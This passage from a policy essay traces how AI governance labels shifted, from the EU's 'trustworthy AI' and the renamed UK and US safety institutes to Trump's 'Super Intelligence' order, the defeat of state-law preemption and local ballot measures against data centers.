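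A Commission spokesperson defended the group by citing its members' range of expertise and saying they had not worked only on ethics. The text of the guidelines is a better defence. Klöver and Fanta, who are scathing about industry's influence on the process, still found the result "remarkably concrete". For instance, developers should assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when AI decisively affects their lives. But the guidelines were voluntary, so a company could ignore both recommendations without penalty.

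There is some evidence that the debate about ethics delayed regulation. The group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because members feared that the ethics guidelines would be late, and it had not resumed when the guidelines came out in April 2019. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI policy, and two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had ignored its own experts. Yet the Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, so the debate may have delayed regulation in Europe by some months but did not replace it.

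### Which duties came with the wording

The proposed AI Act adopted five of the guidelines' seven requirements. In a footnote, the Commission called environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act", although such goals had fitted easily under the label while it was voluntary. Under the proposal, companies would have to put certain "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, policing and migration, through a "conformity assessment" before selling them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) puts high-risk systems at an estimated 10–15% of all AI systems and describes how large technology companies lobbied for permission to do these assessments themselves.

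The final Act still mentions the guidelines by name, but in its weakest parts. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the preamble cites them, and one passage encourages companies to voluntarily adopt further requirements based on them. The binding duties are in the articles, where some of Metzinger's red lines also reappeared. The Act, which became law in 2024, bans social scoring, restricts live face recognition by police in public places and requires chatbots to be recognisable as machines, but it exempts military systems. Companies could not threaten to walk out of parliament as they could with an expert group.

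What "trustworthy" means in practice now depends heavily on technical standards. The Act leaves details such as how a company should measure bias to standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that these private organisations are made up largely of experts from technology companies and meet in private. According to the campaign group's figures, reported by Kroet (2025) in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 55% of the main committee's 143 members come from industry. That share can't show that the standards are weak, but the committee is a sensible place to look for industry capture because whoever writes the standards decides which systems pass.

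The label has also created a market. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) examines an international catalogue of tools and quality marks for trustworthy AI, and cites critics who still find many ethics guidelines "toothless". Floridi predicted this market in 2020, saying that companies expected to make a lot of money from auditing AI systems.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Technology executives met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in late April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. Within a week, the EU's institutions began moving towards a deal to postpone the duties by 16 months and extend simpler rules to companies with up to 750 employees. The Commission had proposed a delay months earlier, so the meeting cannot be the whole explanation.

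People who want outright bans have gone back to "red lines", the phrase that the expert group deleted. The Future Society, a non-profit, helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which asks governments for enforceable limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a later closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, some of them from leading AI companies. Companies are evidently still willing to discuss red lines, at least when they don't have to sign a commitment.

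### The teams behind the principles

In 2018, Google published its AI principles and set up a Responsible Innovation team to apply them. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes specialists in ethics, human rights and racial justice who worked with product teams to check for fairness, privacy and safety. Google's ethics researchers were a separate group. Fortune (2021) reported that Google reorganised that group after the conflict in which Timnit Gebru lost her job, and that the executive who had dismissed her no longer oversaw it.

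In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division, saying this would centralise governance across its products. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a Wired article from January 2024, reports that some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers. Google was splitting up the team of about 30 when the article appeared, and a spokesman told Wired that 90% of the team was going to trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse and harmful content. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) repeats that figure.

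The transfer may not have been a demotion, since a large department with its own testing staff may be harder for a product manager to ignore than a small team of ethicists. In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it would invest more in testing within trust and safety, and that other responsible AI teams would join Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

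In August 2026 Google was preparing to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility in the opposite direction. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that they would leave DeepMind in early September for the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access. The move would give up any advantage Google gained in 2024 by putting this work close to the models.

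Google was not alone in reorganising such work. In 2023, Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* said that the largest AI firms had recently "fired or trimmed down their ethics teams". The technology industry was cutting many kinds of jobs at the time, so these cuts may not reflect hostility to ethics. Teams that work on catastrophic risk are not obviously more secure. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed such risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A team depends on its employer for its budget and access to products, whatever the team is called.

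### Public promise or cover

On the more hopeful reading, the labels "responsible" and "trustworthy" get critics into discussions with companies and commit those companies to promises that employees, journalists and legislators can later quote. Google's 2018 principles included a promise not to build AI for weapons. Google had to drop it publicly in February 2025, which made the change easy to report and criticise. But the promise lasted less than seven years, and nobody outside Google could enforce it.

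On the other reading, the label weakens criticism. Companies hire critics or invite them onto committees, and legislators conclude that somebody is already dealing with the problem. In a January 2019 white paper, Google argued that existing rules and self-regulation would be enough "in the vast majority of instances". The title of Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* makes the charge in general terms.

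Microsoft's conduct in Washington state in 2019 fits both readings, because the company was willing to accept a real duty but also spoke of responsible use while opposing a heavier one. It supported a bill that would have required sellers of face recognition to let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. It opposed a stricter bill that would have suspended government use of the technology. When legislators in the state's House of Representatives added a requirement that a system be independently confirmed to work equally well for all skin tones and genders before any use, Microsoft opposed that too. The House bill stalled. A spokesperson said the company believed in "strong regulation" to make sure that people use face recognition responsibly.

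Companies have most of the evidence that would help decide between the readings. Their records would show how often a responsible AI team stopped or changed a product, and whether this became rarer after a reorganisation. Outsiders could compare companies that published principles with similar ones that did not, before and after publication. They could also check whether companies usually lobby against bills that would turn their own principles into law, in which case the principles are probably a substitute for regulation.

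In the European group, at least, several critics did not become quieter once they were inside. Pachl and Metzinger publicly attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared. The digital rights group Access Now, which takes some money from technology companies, also criticised industry's dominance of the group and kept calling for red lines.

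## Governments replace "safety" with "security" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence"

An expert group spent months defining "trustworthy AI" for the European Commission. Britain and the United States have changed their official terms much faster, usually through an announcement by a minister or president. In November 2023 each country announced an "AI Safety Institute", and by June 2025 neither used that name. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence" too. After a name change, the same staff can carry on with the same work, but a government can also cut that work when it changes the name, which makes the cut look like a change of wording.

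### The summit and its critics

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His government focused on the danger that criminals or hostile states could misuse "frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models), for example to make a biological weapon, and the danger that people could lose control of it. The government mostly left discrimination and job losses to other meetings.

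Two days before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak. Britain's Trades Union Congress coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and the largest American union federation signed it. The signers called the summit a missed opportunity because it had pushed aside the workers and communities most affected by AI. They pointed out that algorithms were already getting people fired and marking them as bad loan risks because of their postcode. They objected to somebody else deciding which problems counted, not to making AI safe. Richard Moore's group had made the same objection when the organisers of Earth Day turned it away.

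The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave "AI safety" a much wider meaning in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She said governments had to address the "full spectrum" of risk, including threats to individuals, communities, institutions and humanity as a whole. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that threw an elderly man off his health plan was not "existential" for him. This was frame extension using the other camp's own word. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at Bletchley also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but its particular concern was frontier AI.

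Sunak's new institute had a wider remit than his summit. He said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* later reported. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its mandate included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti.

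### How much should "safety" cover?

By March 2024, some people in the older safety camp thought the term had grown too broad. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making sure banks use it to lend fairly were different problems that needed different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name the specific harm that worried them, such as deepfakes.

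There was also a political reason for a narrower term. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee worried that a broad definition of AI safety tied preventing bioweapons, which hardly anyone opposes, to disputes over content moderation. Conservatives might then come to see all of AI safety as "woke AI". A recent example was Google's Gemini model producing pictures of America's founding fathers as Black men.

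Albergotti argued for a narrow meaning of "AI safety", comparing it to the work of the American agency that protects people from injury at work. He thought it would be absurd to make that agency responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. But Nixon could put several kinds of pollution under the EPA because they were connected. Supporters of a broad "AI safety" need to show a similar connection, and they have at least part of one. A developer releases the same model to everyone, so an inspector could test it before release for both bias and help with weapons. This argument works better for chatbots than for workforce skills, which testing a model won't improve.

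Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", denied that the meaning of "safety" was expanding. She said academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used the term broadly, and the British had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. Sunak's agenda for the summit supports her account, but his description of the institute does not. She also thought a broad definition of safety had support in both parties, since it included teenagers' mental health and fraud against the elderly.

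Yudkowsky suspected that people who worked on bias were widening the word "safety" to kill off efforts against extinction. But at least one prominent person on their side rejected the label. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, urged people concerned with present harms to resist it in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023), published two weeks after the summit.

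Chen conceded that "safe AI" was smart politics. Politicians need a phrase that holds several interest groups together, and President Biden's order of October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI had combined protections in housing, work and education with rules for frontier models. But Chen objected that the word favours certain remedies, because an official who hears a demand for safety will think of standards, audits and reporting requirements. In his view, such measures do not change the constant surveillance and declining power of workers that make AI profitable. For example, the software that sets the pace in a warehouse might pass an audit for racial bias and still time each worker's every movement.

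He took his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s, the Truman administration presented racial equality as a "right to safety and security" and promised to protect Black Americans from the "lawless violence" of white mobs. Murakawa argues that this wording made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers then worked to modernise the police and make procedures fairer, and prisons grew.

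This history is a reason to be careful about wording, but it doesn't show that the wording caused the outcome. Southern senators could block stronger civil rights laws under any name, so Truman might have achieved no more with a better phrase. An audit may be worth having even if it doesn't change the pace of work. Chen explains well why officials prefer some demands to others, but he doesn't show that unions would get more by staying outside the coalition.

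### "Security" in London

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He insisted that its work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, to explain what the new name meant.

According to the letter, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said other programmes in his department were dealing with those, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He had also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and he said the institute worked closely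 with Ministry of Defence scientists.

Much of the remit stayed the same. The institute had already worked on crime and security. Kyle also ended his letter by warning that the risk may come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them, a danger that the word "security" does not obviously suggest. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, which kept "safety" in its title.

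"Won't change" was therefore roughly true for researchers who worked on weapons or loss of control, but untrue for anyone who had relied on Sunak's promise about bias. In his letter, Kyle did not announce any change to the institute's budget or total staff. Neither he nor his critics said how many people at the institute had worked on bias, so it is hard to tell whether it dropped work already under way or mostly an intention to do it.

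Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned". He thought it was unclear who would now deal with the harms the government had promised to tackle through its own institute, and he warned that further scandals over bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical concerns.

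The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, had a different complaint. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, accepted that national security was at stake but thought AI itself was one of the threats to it. Frontier models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the renamed government institute might investigate this. But she feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would clear such systems for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. The new name did not end the argument about scope, because people can disagree about what makes a country secure as easily as about what makes AI safe.

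The institute's later work was broader than its new name suggests. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Its researchers also helped run a large study of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, which appeared in *Science* that December. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, included survey results on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. The institute dropped bias, as Kyle had told it to, but otherwise seems to have interpreted "security" broadly.

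Kyle could have removed bias from the institute's remit without renaming it, since one sentence in a letter was enough, but the new name made the decision easier to defend. Few people would expect a security institute to deal with a discriminatory welfare algorithm, whereas an AI safety institute would have to explain why it didn't. Kyle said the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of such an organisation. He may also have wanted to please the new US administration, which had made its dislike of "AI safety" plain that same week, though his letter doesn't mention this.

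### Washington drops the word

The work of the US AI Safety Institute changed before its name did. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In March, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent new terms to the outside researchers who worked with the institute. The terms no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" as expected skills. NIST also asked the researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in order to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

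The deletions covered both camps' labels and the one companies prefer, but the work asked of researchers also changed. An earlier version had encouraged them to find and fix models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth. The new version no longer invited that work under any label, even from anyone who had joined to do it.

On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test commercial models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and remain the companies' main government contact for such tests. Its other duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the department considered burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. That autumn the centre evaluated models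 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were less secure than American ones.

Money probably had little to do with the new name. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, while Britain had started its effort with £100 million, so there was not much to save. The institute's staff and remit also changed, but Trump's election explains those changes better than any label does. His administration was removing diversity and fairness from federal programmes of every kind, and it revoked Clinton's environmental justice order. An "AI Security Institute" with a fairness programme would almost certainly have lost that programme in 2025 too.

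The attendee behind the 2024 warning from the White House's advisory committee had feared that disputes over bias would make all safety work look partisan. "Safety" did become an unwelcome word in Washington, but the tests for weapons and cyberattacks survived. The political attack damaged the label and the work on fairness far more than the rest, so officials apparently could distinguish between the kinds of work it covered. People who feared extinction lost a name that some of them had used for a decade, but they kept a government office that tested frontier models.

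By June 2026, both replacement words, "innovation" and "security", appeared in the title of a U.S. presidential order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

### From "Safety" to "Impact"

The international summits also changed names. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He noted that this had been the conference's title a couple of years earlier and said he wanted to talk about opportunity instead.

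A summit has no permanent staff or budget, so its name mostly shows what the host wants to discuss. The agenda widened after Bletchley. The French summit spent much of its time on investment, jobs and the public interest, and the Indian summit on uses of AI in poorer countries, subjects that the signers of the 2023 letter had wanted discussed. But the meetings still covered safety after the word was dropped from the title. In Seoul, where the summit's title had no theme, 16 companies made commitments on frontier AI safety that were more specific than anything they had agreed to at Bletchley.

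A wider agenda did not bring more agreement either, and Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about security, according to The Independent. The network of national safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later. Its members could hardly have kept "safety" in the title after two of the most important institutes had dropped the word. The new name describes what the institutes' staff do, and a government that dislikes regulation has little reason to object to measurement.

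### A new name in a week

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would "officially" rename AI because "artificial" made it seem "fake". The same day, an official in the State Department's bureau for international organisations emailed colleagues asking them to replace every "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026) reported the email for the Associated Press.

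Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and his order refers to no other consultation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). He signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. By comparison, the term "the environment" took most of a decade to get from Lynton Caldwell's article into federal law.

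"Artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy for a research workshop. The White House argued that the old term suggests machines that merely copy human thinking, while today's systems amplify human ingenuity and make new things possible in science and medicine. Trump's order says the new name should reflect "the limitless opportunities they create for the American people". These reasons all concern the technology's promise, whereas the words "safety" and "security" at least made the public aware that something could go wrong.

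The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. It also uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. A program that predicts which tenants will pay rent late is therefore "Super Intelligence" in a federal memo, even though the law that governs it still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

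None of this moves money or staff, or changes what the law covers. But Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was given 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" to Congress. The definition could matter a lot if Congress adopted it, because laws on research funding and technical standards depend on the current definition of AI. Wiley's lawyers expected the proposed definition to reflect Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he opposed new international bodies to govern the technology and supported model testing, cooperation on cybersecurity and action against criminal uses. The renamed American centre was already working on much of what he supported.

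For now, most of the burden falls on people who have to work with both terms. In *AI by any other name?*, written for privacy professionals, Dickey points out that a company may find "SI" in a federal document while its contracts, its suppliers' questionnaires and its state's laws all use "AI". The terms may refer to the same systems in one setting but not in another, especially if Congress later defines them differently.

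### Who uses the new term

On 8 October Trump announced on Truth Social that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, reported for Axios that the White House was still using "AI" that day. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported that later that month the State Department extended the use of "super intelligence" to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records.

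Two months after the order, federal officials were mostly complying, but they still used the old term in places. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, looked at several departments' websites for Newsweek. A State Department page introduced an agreement on supply chains as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. One was called MAESTRO, short for Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization. The scientists had presumably chosen these names before anyone told them to use the new term, and names that form acronyms are hard to change.

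Scientists adopted the term "nano" without being ordered to because funding came with it. Agencies that write "SI" avoid trouble with the president, but laboratories gain nothing from using the term unless future grants favour it. If grants do, relabelling may spread quickly.

California openly rejected the change on 30 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". Newsom's order had little practical effect, because Trump's order applied only to the federal executive branch. The announcement, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), described it as "declaring the obvious" and joked that super intelligence was not coming from the White House.

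The laws that Newsom signed at the same time did more. Employers in California may no longer rely only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and must disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. Developers of tools that help doctors make decisions must take reasonable steps to reduce known bias. Companies that make genetic material to order must check who their customers are, to keep dangerous biological material from people who might misuse it. The governor's office called the collection an "AI safety framework". The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, had similarly grouped children's online safety with independent reviews of the most advanced models.

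The broad meaning that Harris gave "AI safety" in 2023 has survived in Sacramento, along with some protection for workers. This counts against Chen's fear that the word "safety" would crowd out workers' demands. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads the state's union federation, praised the four bills on work and promised to push for more. She spoke of "guardrails" and human oversight, so the unions got their laws without adopting the governor's label. But the laws also give Chen some support, because one of them bans employers from using surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, a modest limit for anyone who objects to surveillance throughout the workplace.

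### A warning turned into praise

Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* (Defense One) that Trump's new name for AI was already a term of art. Researchers and AI companies usually write it as one word and use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in nearly every field. Nick Bostrom had made it famous as the name of a danger, and campaigners had used it in that sense in a 2025 public statement against building such systems.

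Both meanings are now in use. In the first week of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had recently written that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. The Department of Energy, meanwhile, gives awards for "Super Intelligence," the federal term for AI. The two terms look almost identical in writing and sound the same when spoken, so someone who knows only the official meaning might think Sanders wants to ban ordinary uses of AI such as weather forecasting and spam filtering.

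Eric Drexler lost control of "nanotechnology" in a similar way. There is no evidence that Trump chose the name to weaken campaigns against superintelligence, and it could hurt or help them. Campaigners may have to spend time explaining what they mean, but people who thought of superintelligence as science fiction may take warnings about it more seriously now that their own government says it has arrived. A survey could test this by describing the same ban to everyone and changing only the name of the thing banned. Trump himself has not kept the two meanings fully separate. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on 4 December, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

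Kratsios's proposal for a legal definition was due on 28 November. A few days later, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would not go along with the new term. He said Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that had reached, or nearly reached, the high bar the word implies.

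## Coalitions without a shared label: state AI laws and data centers

Unlike the campaign against superintelligence, two other American campaigns never settled on a common name for their supporters. In 2025 a very mixed group stopped Congress from overriding the states' AI laws. In 2026 voters in dozens of towns turned against data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

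### The ten-year ban

Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. In June Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, rewrote the clause to make compliance a condition of eligibility for new federal broadband money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts that money at $500 million and counts nearly 100 state AI laws already in force, with nearly 1,000 more proposed.

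Microsoft, Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios wanted the clause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted predictable rules for companies.

The opponents had very different reasons. State officials were defending their own powers and laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the clause. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, quotes Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, whose first thought was that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children. The legislature meets only every two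 years, so it could not have responded until 2027.

Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also asked senators to remove the clause. In a speech quoted in Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Senator Marsha Blackburn praised the states for protecting children and entertainers. Her own state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 against AI copies of musicians' voices. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the commerce committee, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, and warned that the clause could affect state laws on civil rights. CalMatters (2025) lists the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents. The Teamsters represent truck drivers, who have an obvious interest in state rules on driverless trucks.

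People who fear catastrophe from AI also opposed the clause, though they had little respect for other opponents' reasons. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Blackburn was "focusing on the wrong threats", such as child safety, but agrees with her that Congress should not stop the states from doing a job it had not done itself. Both sides could oppose the clause without either giving way on which threats matter, as one would have had to do in a joint statement of principles.

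Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Demand Progress, a non-profit that works on technology policy, brought together more than 140 civil society groups. The House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, both on the right, opposed the clause separately.

### How the vote reached 99 to 1

Cruz nearly split the opponents on the last weekend of June. He and Blackburn agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, and Cruz said the deal protected children and creative artists. It met Blackburn's main objections but almost no one else's. According to the LessWrong post, it would still ban "anything that would help where it counts". IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that other opponents also rejected the shorter ban, arguing that AI was changing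 quickly and Congress had passed hardly any rules of its own.

On Monday, June 30, Blackburn backed out and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning.

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Brodkin (2025), in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, reports that Cruz accepted defeat and voted against his own plan. In WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, Cruz says the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had a motive to say so, but the Senate was closely divided. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, only four Republicans had to join them.

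Those few Republicans had reasons mostly unrelated to any coalition. Some thought their own states' laws were good, and some did not want to lose popular broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Party leaders were also trying to pass the whole budget before July 4, which made it easier to drop a clause that was losing them votes. The opponents did have to win a vote, because the Senate's parliamentarian had ruled that Cruz's version complied with the rule that keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills.

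Belief in states' rights explains part of the result, though less of Blackburn's opposition than it might seem to. She objected to overriding state laws without a federal replacement, and said states should be free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy.

A second attempt to pass a ban helps to sort out these explanations. In November 2025 Republicans tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill, and their leaders dropped it from that bill too. UnHerd (2025) lists the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley, and governors Gavin Newsom and Ron DeSantis among its opponents. The Republican split could explain both defeats, but the July deadline can't explain the second. The coalition probably widened that split, because evangelicals and bereaved parents could give a conservative senator reasons to defy the White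 House that a union could not offer.

### Preemption without Congress

Trump then acted alone, signing an order on December 11, 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, much as Cruz had wanted to. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts that followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement. Under it, federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

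None of these steps repealed a state law. But Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed, although Colorado's legislators had amended the act before. The coalition could stop a bill in the Senate, but it had no equivalent way to stop a state from weakening its own law.

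### Forty of forty-one

Opposition to data centers began with local residents, who worried about electricity bills, water, noise from cooling systems and generators, and land use. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), Jamil Davis, who organises with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, says people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. He calls the choice of sites "an environmental justice issue". In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser in El Paso says rural Texans had a different grievance. They heard that there was no money for their schools, then saw the state give billions to data centers.

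Data center developers promised jobs and tax revenue. Some people doubted the promises or did not think the jobs and revenue were worth the noise. People who expected AI to take their jobs, or wanted its development to slow down, could oppose the same data centers, because companies need them to train larger models.

People with these complaints shared a demand that city councils and voters could act on, which was not to build data centers locally, or at least not without asking residents. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring their approval for certain large tax subsidies, which data centers also use. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers. Governing reports that the developer there had already withdrawn and that the ban had no formal opposition.

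Many more places voted on November 3, 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives a count by Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks elections.

| What the measures would have done | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers fully or partly | 17 | All passed |
| Suspend development for six months | 3 | All passed |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
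| Express opposition, without binding force | 2 | Both passed |
| Express support, without binding force | 7 | All failed |
| Rezone land, permit a site or approve terms with a developer | 6 | All failed |
| Require extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | Failed (Harwood, North Dakota) |

Other counts differ slightly. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reports 45 measures, from a tracker run by Redbud Consulting, and Mahoney counts nearly 40. Ruddock counts thirteen states, while most reports count ten. They don't disagree about the outcome, and both Rogelberg and Mahoney name Harwood as the industry's only win. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), wrongly described all 41 measures as proposed restrictions, when 13 would have allowed or endorsed development.

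The score is weaker evidence about the whole country than it seems. Nine of the 40 results against the industry were only advisory. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, which people start where opposition is already strong, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. But opposition extended beyond those towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers.

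Democrats did very well nationally that night, but party loyalty explains the data center votes less well than it explains many other results. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments restricting large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, Gage (2026) finds left-wing and pro-Trump populists on the same side of this fight. Rising electricity prices probably did more than any organisation to bring them together.

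### The town that voted the other way

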